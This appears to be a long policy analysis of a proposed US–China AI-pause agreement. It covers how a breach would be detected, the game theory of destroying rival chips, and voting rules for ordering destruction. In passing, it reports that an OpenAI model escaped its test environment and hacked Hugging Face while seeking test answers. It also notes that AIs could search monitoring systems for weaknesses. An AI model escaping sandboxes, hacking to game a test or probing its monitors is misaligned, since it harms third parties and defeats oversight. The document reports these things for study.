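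The most effective campaign in the model destroys 90% of existing compute and the factories, then 90% of all new compute every month. The model's author expects an attack on both data centres and factories to involve several dozen targets. Destroying them would be extremely hard in a country with nuclear weapons. An attack on only the main chip and packaging factories would involve at most about ten targets. If the attack came in the last year before superintelligence, no campaign in the model delayed superintelligence by more than three years.

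The defender can also shorten the delay by reallocating its surviving compute. In the model, the government may give nine-tenths of it to the leading laboratory, which stops serving customers and uses everything for research. This almost cancels out the delay from a combined attack on data centres and factories. If the attack hits only factories, the laboratory may end up with more compute than it would have had without the attack, and superintelligence may arrive sooner.

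Several of the model's assumptions make the attacks look less effective than they might be. In the model, the defending government is determined to race on and pays for new data centres whatever the cost. In reality, some investors would withdraw, and the government might prefer to negotiate. The model also leaves out attacks on other targets, such as electricity supplies. But it assumes that the attacker can destroy the chosen share of compute, which China's military may be unable to do. The software component is probably the least certain part of the model, because nobody has observed AI systems doing most of the research that improves their successors.

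MACD would avoid some of the attackers' problems, because the exposed chips and factories would be within the other side's reach. In the model, each further loss of compute slows research more than the one before, so the last few per cent of compute matter a great deal.

Kokotajlo wants destruction to return both countries to roughly their earlier pace, but the reserves in cold storage could support a faster project even without better software. If the American reserve matched the country's 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and the government gave nine-tenths of it to one laboratory, that laboratory would have more than seven times as much compute as OpenAI had then. Since OpenAI used about half of its compute to serve customers, the laboratory could have nearly fifteen times as much compute for research. The chips would be old after years in storage, but the laboratory could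 start work without replacing them.

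## Whether a violation would be detected and answered in time

For MACD to stop a violator, the other side must notice the breach, confirm it, decide how to respond and destroy the chips, all within the breakout time. Even then, the threat fails if the victim would rather keep its own chips than punish the violator.

### Four delays and one deadline

The time available to detect and answer a breach in 2033 depends on how much the extra chips speed up AI research. Daniel Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the step from fully automated AI research to superintelligence might take about a year, or a few months, without the extra compute. He guesses that ten times as much compute would make progress about three times as fast, and a hundred times as much about ten times as fast. With a hundred times the compute in 2033, a step that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about 36 days. Forethought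 assumes a fivefold speed-up for each tenfold increase in compute, which would shorten the step to about two weeks.

Suppose the United States breaks the agreement in 2033. It could lock the inspectors out on the first day, or train secretly at a declared site while they are still there. All the delays in the table are illustrative.

| Step | Open seizure | Secret training |
|---|---|---|
| China notices the breach | 1 day | 25 days |
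| China becomes sure of it | 1 day | 7 days |
| China decides | 5 days | 5 days |
| China destroys the chips | 2 days | 2 days |
| Total | 9 days | 39 days |
| Time the burst needs | 36 days | 36 days |

China responds to the open seizure with 27 days to spare but to the secret training three days too late, even though it decides and acts equally quickly in both cases.

China's margin in the first case could shrink or disappear. If the burst would have taken four months in 2030 instead of a year, it would take 12 days in 2033, leaving China three days to spare. By 2040, after another hundredfold increase in compute, even the one-year burst would take less than four days, so China would be too late in both cases. The violator could also combine the two methods by training secretly for four weeks and then locking the inspectors out, in which case China's nine-day response would end on day 37.

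If the stock of chips were frozen, China would have much more time to respond. In the earlier example, where a state seizes 500,000 chips to train a model with ten times Astra's training work, breakout would take more than seven months even after a threefold gain in efficiency. China could respond in time even if it took twice the 39 days.

China could also save time by acting before it is sure. If it stopped renewing the continue messages at the first suspicion on day 25, chips with one-week permissions would stop by day 32, and China could investigate afterwards. A mistake would be expensive, at about $17 a day for each idle H100-equivalent, and the United States would probably stop its own messages in return, but both countries could restart their chips once they had settled the matter. Stopping the messages would not work if the violator had secretly disabled the mechanism on the chips.

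### Noticing a breach

Inspectors would notice an open seizure at once, because guards would stop them at the gate and their cameras would go dark. The violator might still blame a fire or a security alert, and the other side could lose days checking the story. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that every new research site should have monitors from the United States, China and perhaps other countries, such as Singapore and Switzerland. If all of them reported the same lockout, a false explanation would be less convincing.

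Secret training is harder to notice. Plan A would separate inference sites from research sites. Inference sites would have slow links between the chips, making training very inefficient, while research sites would have fast links and public logs. To train secretly, a violator would have to restore fast links at an inference site without anyone noticing, or make forbidden work at a research site look permitted.

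Forethought doubts that any monitoring system would be highly reliable against a government that was trying to defeat it. The government might tamper with the monitoring equipment or exploit side channels, which are unintended signals such as a machine's timing or power use. By the 2030s it could also have millions of AIs, each as capable as a human expert, searching the system for weaknesses. Forethought proposes that AIs everywhere should have safeguards that stop them from searching for these weaknesses. It admits this would be tricky, because the people strengthening the system would need AIs to do the same search.

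An incident in July 2026 shows how long outsiders may have to wait to learn what an AI system has done. An OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. When Kokotajlo spoke to Lawfare on 3 August, OpenAI had released only a few details, and two outside organisations had yet to publish their reports. Kokotajlo thinks that if OpenAI had published everything, discussion among outside experts would already have been much better informed. Public logs might well shorten the delay, but someone would still have to find the important lines among the records of millions of chips.

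A violator could also use undeclared sites. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that the search for hidden sites will fail before other controls do, as dangerous training comes to need less compute. Satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. Smaller ones are hard to tell from ordinary buildings. Kokotajlo's team worked through a scenario in which the Chinese Communist Party hides smuggled chips beneath a hydroelectric power station. On the earlier estimate of Astra's training work, 10,000 H100-equivalents would take about ten years to repeat the run, so the other side would have years to find a site of that size. That time would shrink if training became more efficient or the violator linked several such sites.

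### Verification tools in late 2026

A government that wanted to monitor a pause today would have to rely mostly on people. In *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (1 December 2026), David (in Somerville), who says he is not an expert, writes that the technical tools are not ready to deploy. He therefore thinks a treaty to pause training would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites until better tools allowed the data centres to restart. Jeremie Harris, whose company Gladstone AI assessed catastrophic AI risks for the US government in 2024, expects that a deadly accident caused by AI could one day lead Trump and Xi to order a halt. But he told Shapira, in *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, that the technology to confirm with confidence that China had stopped does not exist today.

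AI Frontiers is more optimistic. It would rely on inspectors inside the laboratories, and it compares hiding a forbidden training run from them to getting a plane off a runway without air-traffic control noticing. David also thinks that human inspectors could enforce a pause, but he expects that the data centres would have to be off. If the chips stayed on, inspectors would have to tell forbidden training from permitted work.

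MACD also needs faster detection than an ordinary agreement does. If the penalty were a trade sanction, inspectors would do well to discover a forbidden training run after two months. In the 2033 example, the violator would already have finished by then.

Perrigo (2026), in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, reported in August that a small group of engineers was developing better tools. According to 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo wants engineers to build and test verification devices, kits that convert existing hardware to inference only, and auditing tools that protect private data. He thinks companies should be setting up divisions for this work. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, external equipment that measures power use and network traffic might be enough to monitor older chips, which lack built-in security, but nobody knows whether it would work in every case.

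Money is probably not the main obstacle. Plan A estimates that the first verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add between 0.1% and 1% to the cost of each new data centre. Verification also has support beyond those who want a pause. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure whether slowing AI down would do more good than harm, but they still recommend developing verification technology faster so that countries that distrust each other could make an agreement if they needed one.

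### Whether the victim would act

Even if China learned in time that the United States had started a forbidden burst of AI research, it could still decide not to destroy the American chips. Forethought explains why by comparing MACD with nuclear deterrence. Fear of retaliation stops the United States from launching nuclear weapons at Russia. Under MACD, China would punish the breach by destroying American chips, and the United States could respond by destroying China's, so fear of retaliation would protect the violator. Both countries would lose their data centres if China acted and keep them if it did nothing.

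The United States would be quite likely to retaliate, because otherwise it would have lost its new chips while China kept its own. Nuclear deterrence has a related weakness, since a country that has already suffered a nuclear attack gains little by striking back. But that country has also lost most of what restraint could have protected, whereas China would have to decide while its economy was still intact.

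Politics would make the decision harder. Destroying the chips would cause certain and immediate losses, while the danger from the American project might still be in dispute. Forethought points out that Nvidia successfully lobbied the US government to remove export controls on its chips. The pressure against destroying most of the physical economy would be far greater. The threat also depends on both governments staying convinced for years that a fast burst of AI progress would be unacceptably dangerous. A new president might not share that belief, and an unsure government might deliberate for too long.

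A government has reason to destroy the chips if

probability that the breach is real × reduction in the violator's chance of success × loss if the violator succeeds > cost of destruction.

The cost includes the victim's own chips, which it must expect to lose in retaliation. The table below uses invented numbers and measures losses in years of the victim's national income.

| Situation | Probability that the breach is real | Reduction in the violator's chance of success | Loss if the violator succeeds | Expected benefit of destruction | Cost of destruction |
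|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain breach, found early | 95% | 60 points | 20 years | 11.4 years | 3 years |
| Suspicion only, found early | 20% | 60 points | 20 years | 2.4 years | 3 years |
| Certain breach, found late | 95% | 10 points | 20 years | 1.9 years | 3 years |
| Certain breach, found early, by a government that expects little harm | 95% | 60 points | 4 years | 2.3 years | 3 years |

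The government should act only in the case shown in the top row. In each of the other rows, a single unfavourable number is enough to make the harm from destruction outweigh the benefit.

If the government waits for more evidence, it becomes surer of the breach, but the violator also gets closer to finishing, so destroying the hardware achieves less. An inspection system that provides fairly good evidence early is therefore better than one that provides perfect proof too late. With the 20-year loss, a government that can cut the violator's chance of success by 60 percentage points needs to be only 25% sure of the breach. At 30 points it needs to be 50% sure, and at 15 points it would only break even if it were certain.

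The economic loss from destroying hardware would also grow as more of the economy came to depend on AI, Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours, and it would be significant from the start. If the loss rose from three years of income to ten, a government that could still cut the violator's chance by 60 points would have to be 83% sure before acting. It would also have to reach that confidence sooner, because the burst would be faster by then.

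A threat can deter without being certain, but it may have to be very likely. Suppose the violator values success at ten years of its income and would lose three years' worth if the other side destroyed its chips. Ignoring other risks, it would expect to gain from a breach unless it put the chance of punishment above about 77%. If it valued success at only three years of income, a 50% chance would be enough to deter it. MACD is therefore weakest against the government that expects the most from superintelligence, which is also the most likely to break the agreement.

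Forethought expects a violator to prepare to destroy the other side's data centres as soon as that side discovers the secret training. This would also give the victim a reason to act. If the United States were the violator and China thought it was about to lose its chips anyway, China would have little to gain from restraint. It might do best to act at once, before the United States realised that it knew. For fear of retaliation to restrain China, the United States would have to leave China's chips alone.

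### Models copied before the chips are gone

Forethought fears that if the violator kept copying its models and research results to other sites, even an interrupted burst would give it a decisive head start in the race to rebuild. Limits on outgoing network traffic could slow the copying, but someone could still carry out a terabyte of weights on a pocket-sized drive.

The copies would be much less useful without chips to run them on, but Plan A leaves each country a reserve of chips in cold storage. Suppose China destroys the American data centres when the United States is halfway through the 36-day burst, and the American reserve has a hundredth as much compute as those data centres had. By Kokotajlo's rule, research on the reserve would be a tenth as fast, so the second half of the burst would take about six months instead of 18 days. If China acted when the burst was nine-tenths complete,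 the rest would take a little over a month.

Destroying the chips would gain China some time, but China would probably stay behind. In Forethought's account, China's reserve would be about a tenth the size of the American one, so it would move at about a third of the speed, and it would not have the copied results. The value of destroying the chips would therefore depend on what China could do with the extra months. It could try to negotiate or to sabotage the American project. It could also attack the American reserve, but that would be much more likely to start a war.

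Kokotajlo wants MACD to make progress reversible, but copying is a serious problem for that aim. He says in the 80,000 Hours interview that nobody can really uninvent an algorithm. He uses this to argue against letting software advance while the number of chips is fixed, but it applies equally to anything a violator learns in a secret burst. The violator would keep that knowledge even if MACD took away its extra chips.

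### How Plan A's authors reply

The proposal relies mainly on a live public record of research to detect violations. This is a good answer to worries about slow or gullible auditors, and it makes it harder for a company to mislead its own government. It works less well in Forethought's scenario, where a government falsifies the record, because competitors can only raise the alarm about work that appears in the logs.

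Kokotajlo estimates a threefold speed-up for each tenfold increase in compute, which leaves more than twice as much time in 2033 as the fivefold estimate that Forethought attributes to his own team. He told Lawfare that Plan A could go ahead without MACD, but with more risk. He calls MACD a fail-safe. The agreement would rely first on openness and ordinary diplomacy, so a failure of MACD would matter only if those had already failed.

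80,000 Hours host Luisa Rodriguez suggested to Kokotajlo that China might break the agreement because it expected the United States to protect its own economy instead of punishing the breach. Kokotajlo replied that the major powers would at least be able to destroy the chips, and would do so despite the damage if a project threatened them badly enough.

Rodriguez then asked whether the loss might be so large that nobody would act, which would leave the world with a much faster burst than if there had been no deal. Kokotajlo said this worried him and described a scenario in which, after several successful years, a new American president strongly favours AI. Safety research has made real progress, and some companies say they can now reach superintelligence safely. Other governments are less sure, but they think things will probably be fine and are reluctant to wreck their economies over a danger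 that may never materialise. The United States doubts they will carry out their threat and goes ahead.

Kokotajlo considers even this outcome much better than what he expects without a deal. The world would have had several more years to understand AI and examine the companies' safety arguments. The other governments would also have judged the risk too small to justify destroying the chips, since he says they would have acted if they had expected the United States to use superintelligence to conquer the world.

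His reply deals well with the bottom row of the table, where the government believes the violator's success would do little harm. If that belief is correct, the government is right not to punish the breach. The reply does not cover a government that believes the danger is great but hesitates a few days too long, or one that discovers the burst only when it is almost over. In his example, the American companies announce their plans and everyone has time to debate them. Forethought worries mainly about a secret burst, which would leave no time for debate.

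The governments could also be wrong about the danger. Kokotajlo says his greatest concern about Plan A is that regulators will approve something very dangerous. He thinks openness gives them the best chance of judging correctly. He says anyone who still considers the risk too high should prefer Plan S, the complete shutdown.

In the Lawfare interview, Kokotajlo also argues that without MACD, frightened governments might fire missiles at each other's data centres anyway, and that MACD would give them a less dangerous way to disable them. This is a reasonable answer to the fear that punishing a breach would start a world war. But the economic loss, on which Forethought bases its argument, would be just as large if the chips were disabled without missiles.

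Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that Forethought's concerns are real and that he would be very happy with a version of Plan A that banned new data centres and allowed more progress in software. With fewer chips, a burst would be slower, so governments would have more time to respond and less to lose by acting. He still has reasons to prefer his own version, including the safety benefits of extra compute. If chips keep accumulating, making them easier to destroy would make the threat against a violator more believable, but a government could also more easily destroy them over something like a tariff dispute.

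## Destroying chips for reasons unrelated to the pause

A government that destroyed a rival's chips over a tariff would expect to lose its own in return. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he expects this threat to stop countries from destroying each other's compute over a failed trade deal. But a government might accept that loss if it were at war, feared a faster-growing rival, or was reacting to an alarm that later proved false. And in a trade dispute, a government could avoid most of the loss by switching off a few chips for a short time.

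### Pressure in a trade dispute

Suppose China withheld the continue messages from one million American H100-equivalents for a week. At the earlier estimate of $17 a day for each, the idle hardware would cost its owners about $120 million. Their customers might lose much more, but the owners' loss is small compared with a tariff on hundreds of billions of dollars of trade. China could blame a technical fault and see whether Washington became more willing to compromise, and the United States could do the same to Chinese chips. Both governments would then want a way to bypass the locks, and either could also use a bypass to resume training.

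Both countries have used their control over supplies as leverage before. After American tariffs rose in April 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, which many electronic products need. It announced wider restrictions in October and suspended them after Trump and Xi met at the end of that month.

The American chip restrictions show how a target responds to this kind of pressure. Washington limited sales of advanced chips to China in 2022 and blocked orders through foreign affiliates in 2023. Many Chinese companies then rented chips abroad, which the licensing rule of November 2026 is meant to prevent. In The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, the Shanghai investor Bob Chen calls the short-term effect of the latest measures a "total lockdown" and expects them to push Chinese companies towards domestic chips. Alibaba says it is training its next Qwen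 models on its own chips, and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's.

These restrictions are only a partial analogy. They are about AI, and they stop new supplies and rentals while chips already in Chinese data centres keep working. Withholding continue messages would shut down, within days, chips that companies had paid for and built their business on. Under Plan A, Chinese companies could not avoid this by buying domestic chips, because those would need American messages too.

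Even a suspected kill switch can cause a dispute. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip designed to comply with American export limits. The regulator claimed that, according to American experts, the technology for tracking Nvidia's chips and disabling them remotely was mature. It gave no public proof, and it may have wanted to steer buyers towards Chinese chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had kill switches and argued that adding them would help hackers. Under MACD both governments would know that the switches existed, and each would hold one. China might accept that more readily than a switch held only by the United States, but every unexplained fault would still raise suspicion.

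### A crisis over Taiwan

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that a conflict between the United States and China could well begin for reasons other than AI, before either government takes very advanced AI seriously. Some of the forecasters behind AI 2027 now expect superintelligence only in the 2030s, which leaves more years in which a war could come first. A successful pause until 2040 would add more years.

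Suppose China blockades Taiwan in 2033, and neither China nor the United States has broken the rules on AI. At the scenario's growth rate, more than 99% of their chips were made after the agreement, so each country can switch off nearly all of the other's. The American military uses AI to find targets, steer drones and defend its networks. If those systems run on chips in Mongolia, China could weaken American forces on the first day of fighting by switching off the chips. The United States could do the same to China.

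Military commanders would object to depending on hardware that an enemy could switch off, and would probably demand chips that were exempt from the agreement. Exempt chips would make an opening attack less useful, but the other side would have to trust that nobody was training forbidden models on them, so a large exemption would undermine the pause. The reserves in cold storage would help a little, since a government at war could switch them on, but by 2033 they might equal only about 1% of the chips exposed to attack.

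The war would also revive the danger MACD is supposed to prevent. Both countries would probably expel enemy inspectors from their data centres, and neither could then be sure the other had not resumed training. In Kokotajlo's example, a project one year from superintelligence in 2029 might be only about a month away in 2033. Each government would therefore have a few weeks to decide whether to trust its enemy or destroy the enemy's chips. As Forethought notes, a government that fears a rival's burst is also tempted to start its own first.

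### The mutual fear of a first strike

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked whether fear of each other could drive two rational opponents to attack even if both preferred peace, and looked for an explicit model of the problem. In the version in his book *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) imagines going downstairs at night with a gun and meeting a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

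In the model, peace is worth 1 to each player and a simultaneous attack is worth 0. A player who attacks alone gets *h*, and his victim gets −*h*. Each player also has a fixed chance of attacking when he should not, perhaps through a mistake, irrationality or a hidden preference for war. Both players know these chances. A player prefers to attack if the other's fixed chance of attacking is above 1 − *h*.

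With *h* at 0.5, the threshold is 50%. If both players have a fixed chance of 20%, holding back is worth 0.64 to each and attacking 0.4, so both hold back. If both chances are 80%, holding back is worth only 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack. If only one player's chance is 80%, the other attacks in self-defence, and the first, expecting this, attacks too. In this model, fear changes nobody's choice until either player's chance passes the threshold, and then both attack.

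The same reasoning works with losses alone. Let *a* be what a country loses if its rival strikes first, *b* what it loses if it strikes first itself, and *p* the chance it gives to being struck. Waiting costs *p* × *a* on average and striking costs *b*, so the country strikes if

*p* > *b* ÷ *a*.

This is a special case of Schelling's general formula, which compares the loss from attacking by mistake (here *b*) with the loss from holding back by mistake (here *a* − *b*).

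Under MACD, *b* depends mainly on whether the rival can still retaliate. As an invented example, suppose each country would lose three years of national income if its chips were destroyed. A country that struck first would also lose 0.3 years of income through lost trade and goodwill, whether or not the rival retaliated. In wartime, destroying the rival's chips would also bring a military benefit worth one year of income.

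| Chance that the first strike prevents a reply | Strikes in peacetime if it puts the chance of being struck above | Strikes in wartime if it puts the chance of being struck above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Never strikes | 77% |
| 25% | 85% | 52% |
| 50% | 60% | 27% |
| 75% | 35% | 2% |
| 90% | 20% | Strikes even if it expects no attack |

In the top row, striking first does not save the country's own chips, so *b* is close to *a* and there is little reason to hurry. In peacetime *b* is even slightly higher than *a*, because the attacker loses both its chips and the goodwill. In lower rows, a first strike is more likely to save the attacker's chips, so less fear of being struck is enough to prompt one. War makes every row more dangerous. The wartime figures may still be too high, because being struck first would probably also do more harm in a war.

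The method of destruction largely determines which row applies. If chips need continue messages to keep running, the victim can retaliate by not sending them. If China stopped the American chips and bombed the station that sends messages to Chinese chips, the Chinese chips would still stop when their permissions ran out. To avoid this, China would have to break the locks on its chips or steal the American codes beforehand. Shutdown commands are a less reliable way to retaliate, because the attacker may have cut the victim's communications. An attacker might also block the troops or destroy the missiles that the victim would need to retaliate physically.

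Short permissions make the reply more effective. With one-week permissions, the attacker's chips would stop working within a week, while 90-day permissions might keep them working through most of a short war.

Capture is more worrying. If China took the American chips intact and used them in place of its own, its loss *b* might be small even if the United States stopped every Chinese chip.

Schelling shows that a country can benefit from being less able to surprise its rival. In his example, a player attacks first if the chance that his opponent will attack is above 50%. That chance is fixed at 60%, so he attacks, and both end up with nothing. If he clearly could not achieve surprise, his threshold would rise to 67%, and both would do better by holding back. Schelling compares this to two distrustful partners who each put a padlock on a shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other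 should buy it for him. For the same reason, the United States should want China to have a secure way to stop American chips after an attack, and should perhaps help it maintain backup stations.

In a crisis, though, both countries would try to protect their chips. In a passage from *Arms and Influence*, reprinted in *The worst military confrontation is one in which each side thinks it can win* (2026), Schelling describes how railways and army reserves made mobilisation hard to stop in 1914. Stopping was also dangerous, and countries prepared for war by taking the same steps they would take to start one. During a blockade of Taiwan, the United States might send guards to its data centres in Mongolia, ship chips home or test a way around the locks. Each step would protect American chips from a first strike, but China could reasonably read it as preparation for an American first strike or a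 secret training run.

### False alarms and intruders

Schelling's threshold model doesn't explain how fear can grow step by step, so he adds a warning system. The less evidence the system needs to report an attack, the less likely it is to miss an aeroplane, but the more likely it is to mistake a seagull for one. A government that becomes more afraid will usually accept weaker evidence, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake. Its rival then has more to fear and may lower its own standard of evidence too. Depending on how strongly each side reacts, their fear either levels off or keeps growing.

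If Chinese chips in Canada stop unexpectedly, the cause could be a broken cable, a hacker or the start of an American attack. The table assumes that the Chinese warning system would recognise 95% of real attacks.

| Situation | Chance of an attack that month | Chance of a false alarm that month | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime | 0.1% | 1% | 9% |
| Taiwan crisis | 5% | 1% | 83% |
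| Taiwan crisis with damaged cables and many cyberattacks | 5% | 10% | 33% |

The same alarm that China could safely ignore in peacetime would push its estimate above every threshold in the wartime column during the crisis. If the crisis made false alarms ten times as common, the alarm would be much weaker evidence, but Chinese officials might not realise this in time. Even a correct estimate of 33% could be enough for China to strike if striking first had an even chance of preventing the reply.

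The decision would be easier if officials could wait. A chip that has missed its messages is undamaged, so they could check the cable and telephone Washington before doing anything irreversible. But waiting would look dangerous if they feared that American troops would seize the data centres within hours, or that the attack would soon cut off their own means of reply. Schelling also points out that a government's decision in a crisis can depend on who happens to be in the room and which studies are finished.

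A third country that wanted the United States and China to harm each other might exploit this by interrupting the messages and leaving evidence that pointed to one of them. Wildeford and Delaney warn in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style and way of operating, which would make an attack hard to attribute. An intruder might also not be working for a government. According to 80,000 Hours, the OpenAI model that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 was looking for the answers to a test. If a similar system broke into the message network for some equally narrow reason, each government would probably still suspect the other first.

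### Countries with less to lose

The table of thresholds assumes equal losses for both countries, but a country that relies less on AI compute loses less when everyone's chips stop working. Suppose destroying all exposed chips would cost China $1 trillion and the United States $3 trillion. Without fear of attack as a motive, China would still consider this a net gain if it valued each dollar of American loss at more than 33 cents, while the United States would have to value each dollar of Chinese loss at more than $3. In peacetime, both would probably value the other's losses at close to zero, or even negatively, since they trade with each other. In a war over Taiwan, China could easily value American losses at more than 33 cents on the dollar.

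Plan A would shrink the American advantage in compute by 2040, which would probably make the two countries' losses more equal. The number of chips is only a rough guide to those losses, because a country with few chips may depend on them for hospitals and banks, while one with many may use a large part of them for advertising. Destroying a country's chips would also harm companies elsewhere that rent them.

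Host countries and outsiders could have much less to lose than either power. Mongolia would host the American data centres, but if its share in them were small, it would lose little if they were destroyed. Kokotajlo says that North Korea probably should not have the power to destroy all compute, while the major powers should. He expects complicated negotiations over who gets this power and thinks they could plausibly prevent a good agreement. An outsider with missiles or skilled hackers might be able to destroy chips even if no agreement gave it that power.

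For the United States and China, the reserves in cold storage have the opposite effect, because they would leave China with a tenth of the American compute. China would still keep what it had learned from published research, which Forethought considers a big advantage over its position today. Chinese leaders might care mostly about the immediate losses in a war of a few weeks, but the ten-to-one disadvantage would matter more over a longer rivalry.

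The reserves could also give the United States a motive for preventive destruction, which aims to stop a rival from growing stronger rather than to stop an imminent attack. General destruction would restore most of the lead the United States gave up under Plan A. An American president who thought China was overtaking the United States might see a minor breach or a crisis over Taiwan as an excuse for it.

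A similar motive could arise if one economy grew much faster than the other. The slower country's government might prefer to act now rather than face a stronger rival later. A joint cap on growth would weaken this motive, and so would reserves that reflected each country's current share. But larger Chinese reserves would speed up any breakout that drew on them.

### Strikes on nuclear sites and data centres

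States have attacked technology because they feared it would become a weapon. In September 1980, about a week into the war between Iran and Iraq, Iranian jets bombed Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor but did limited damage. Israel destroyed the reactor in June 1981. Some historians argue that the Israeli strike led Saddam Hussein to begin a larger and more secret weapons programme.

In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's main enrichment sites, although Iran had been negotiating with Washington about its nuclear programme and International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors had been present at the sites. Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency, whose inspectors could no longer verify the location of uranium enriched close to weapons grade. An attack on monitored data centres could similarly cause inspectors to lose track of the surviving chips when both sides most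 needed to know where they were.

These strikes differ from MACD because Iraq and Iran could not destroy comparable facilities in Israel or the United States. For the attackers, *b* was therefore low compared with what they feared from waiting. The strikes show that governments will attack when they expect weak retaliation, but they are poor evidence of what governments would do if they expected to lose as much as they destroyed. Most of the strikes also targeted the programme in dispute, so they resemble punishment for a breach more than an attack for unrelated reasons.

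The Iranian drone attack that damaged Amazon's data centres in March 2026 is closer to an attack unrelated to a pause. No agreement on AI training was at stake, and Iran had no special access to the buildings. Data centres can evidently become targets in an ordinary war. But Iran was much weaker than the United States, attacked an American company's property abroad, and only had to damage a few sites. China would take a far greater risk if it attacked data centres on American soil, and it would have to destroy many more of them to cripple American AI.

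### What an agreement would add

Critics of MAIM, which relies on threats of sabotage without an agreement, doubt that such attacks could stay limited. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and they think a missile strike on a data centre would be even more dangerous. China's leaders might therefore risk American dominance rather than attack, and their threat would then not deter anyone. Wildeford and Delaney also suggest that the United States could instead promise massive retaliation for any sabotage, protect its data centres and keep its progress secret. They call this risky but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear rules.

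They also compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence, in which both sides know what counts as an attack, can see it coming and know who launched it. AI development has no such clear threshold, because a country can approach superintelligence in many small steps. A government that wanted to cripple a rival's economy could call one of those steps intolerable and use it as a pretext to destroy the rival's chips.

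Defenders of MAIM reply in the article's comments that states can agree on red lines in advance. One would be running thousands of AIs that do AI research without human help. They expect this to take months and to be visible to other states. Governments could clarify further lines in official and unofficial talks. Agreed lines would make a false claim of a breach less convincing to other countries, though a government already at war over Taiwan would have little need to make one.

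The defenders also argue that states can already disrupt any large AI project severely. If so, the danger of attacks on chips already exists, and MACD would change how difficult and violent those attacks were. The change would be large for China. The modeller who put the delay from attacks at one to five years considers a pre-emptive Chinese strike almost infeasible today, partly because China's military is much less able than the American one to operate overseas. Under Plan A, China could withhold messages or send troops across a nearby border. The United States is already better able to strike abroad, so MACD would add less to its options.

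The agreement would also change what governments consider acceptable. Wildeford and Delaney point out that people now regard training AI as normal and firing missiles at data centres as outrageous. Under Plan A, forbidden training would be seen as outrageous, and destroying chips would be a recognised response to it. This would help deter violators, but a government that destroyed chips for another reason could more easily present it as legitimate enforcement.

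However, an attack under MACD could kill far fewer people. Kokotajlo hopes that destroying the chips would be an "off-ramp from World War III", though he admits that it could lead to that war instead. In the Taiwan case, a president responding to the blockade could disable some Chinese chips for a week instead of sinking a ship. China might respond in the same way, and both sides could restore the chips after a ceasefire. But if commanders thought that losing the chips would decide the war, they might start shooting before their systems shut down.

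The extra danger depends on how often serious crises occur and how many of them lead to an attack on chips. Suppose there is a 3% chance of such a crisis each year, and that one crisis in ten would lead to an attack without an agreement, compared with four in ten under MACD. The chance of an attack within ten years would then rise from about 3% to 11%. If an attack cost each country three years of national income, this increase would add an expected loss of about three months of income per country. To offset that, the agreement would have to reduce the chance of a catastrophe costing 20 years of income by about 1.3 percentage points.

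That is a small reduction if the danger from a race to superintelligence is anywhere near as large as Kokotajlo believes. If the economy depended so heavily on the exposed chips that losing them cost ten years of income, the agreement would have to reduce the chance of catastrophe by more than four percentage points. The calculation also assumes the same loss with and without the agreement. It would favour MACD more if disabling chips replaced missile strikes on cities, and less if the first disabled chips started a war that would not otherwise have happened. Of the figures in the calculation, governments could do most to lower the four crises in ten, by making it harder for a frightened or opportunistic leader to give the order.

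## Who may order destruction, and what limits misuse

A frightened or opportunistic leader could do less damage if the order to destroy chips needed someone else's consent. MACD has no such requirement. As Kokotajlo described it to 80,000 Hours, the United States and China could each stop the other's new chips without anyone else's consent. Either country could then respond to a breach without delay, but it could also wreck both economies by mistake.

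### How many parties must agree

Suppose three powers each have a 2% chance per year of giving a mistaken order, because of a false alarm, a hacked message or a leader's bad judgement. If any one of them can act alone, ten years contain 30 chances for a mistake, and the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 45%.

If two of the three must agree, the chance that at least two are mistaken in the same year is

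3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.12%,

which comes to about 1.2% over ten years. Even that is too high, because it counts two mistakes as agreement when they happen months apart. If an order lapsed after a week without a second signature, the ten-year risk would be about 1 in 2,000.

Requiring all three to agree would make mistakes even rarer, but it would give a violator a veto, because a state that had broken the agreement would never vote to destroy its own chips. With only two parties, any rule that requires both to agree has the same defect, so the United States and China cannot share the decision unless they bring in another party.

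The table also shows how likely each rule is to produce a response to a real breach, assuming that each compliant party has a 70% chance of ordering destruction and decides independently.

| Who must agree | Mistaken destruction within ten years | Response to a breach by one party | Response to a breach by two allies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two parties | 33% | 70% | Does not apply |
| Any one of three | 45% | 91% | 70% |
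| Any two of three | 1% | 49% | 0% |
| All three | Under 0.01% | 0% | 0% |
| Any two of five | 4% | 92% | 78% |

The two-of-three rule prevents most mistakes but leaves about half of all single breaches unpunished. In the earlier example, a violator that valued success at ten years of its income would hold back only if it thought the chance of punishment was above about 77%, so this rule would not deter it.

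The two-of-five rule looks like the best in the table, because a violator faces four possible accusers and any two of them are enough. But all five countries would need good evidence and a way to stop the chips. Countries with few chips would lose less, so they may give the order more readily. If three of the five each had a 5% yearly chance of giving a mistaken order, the ten-year risk of mistaken destruction would rise from 4% to 12%.

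Scher and colleagues prefer few states to make decisions, so that the agreement can respond and adapt quickly. Their Executive Council would start with only the United States and China and could later admit other states with significant power or leverage over AI development.

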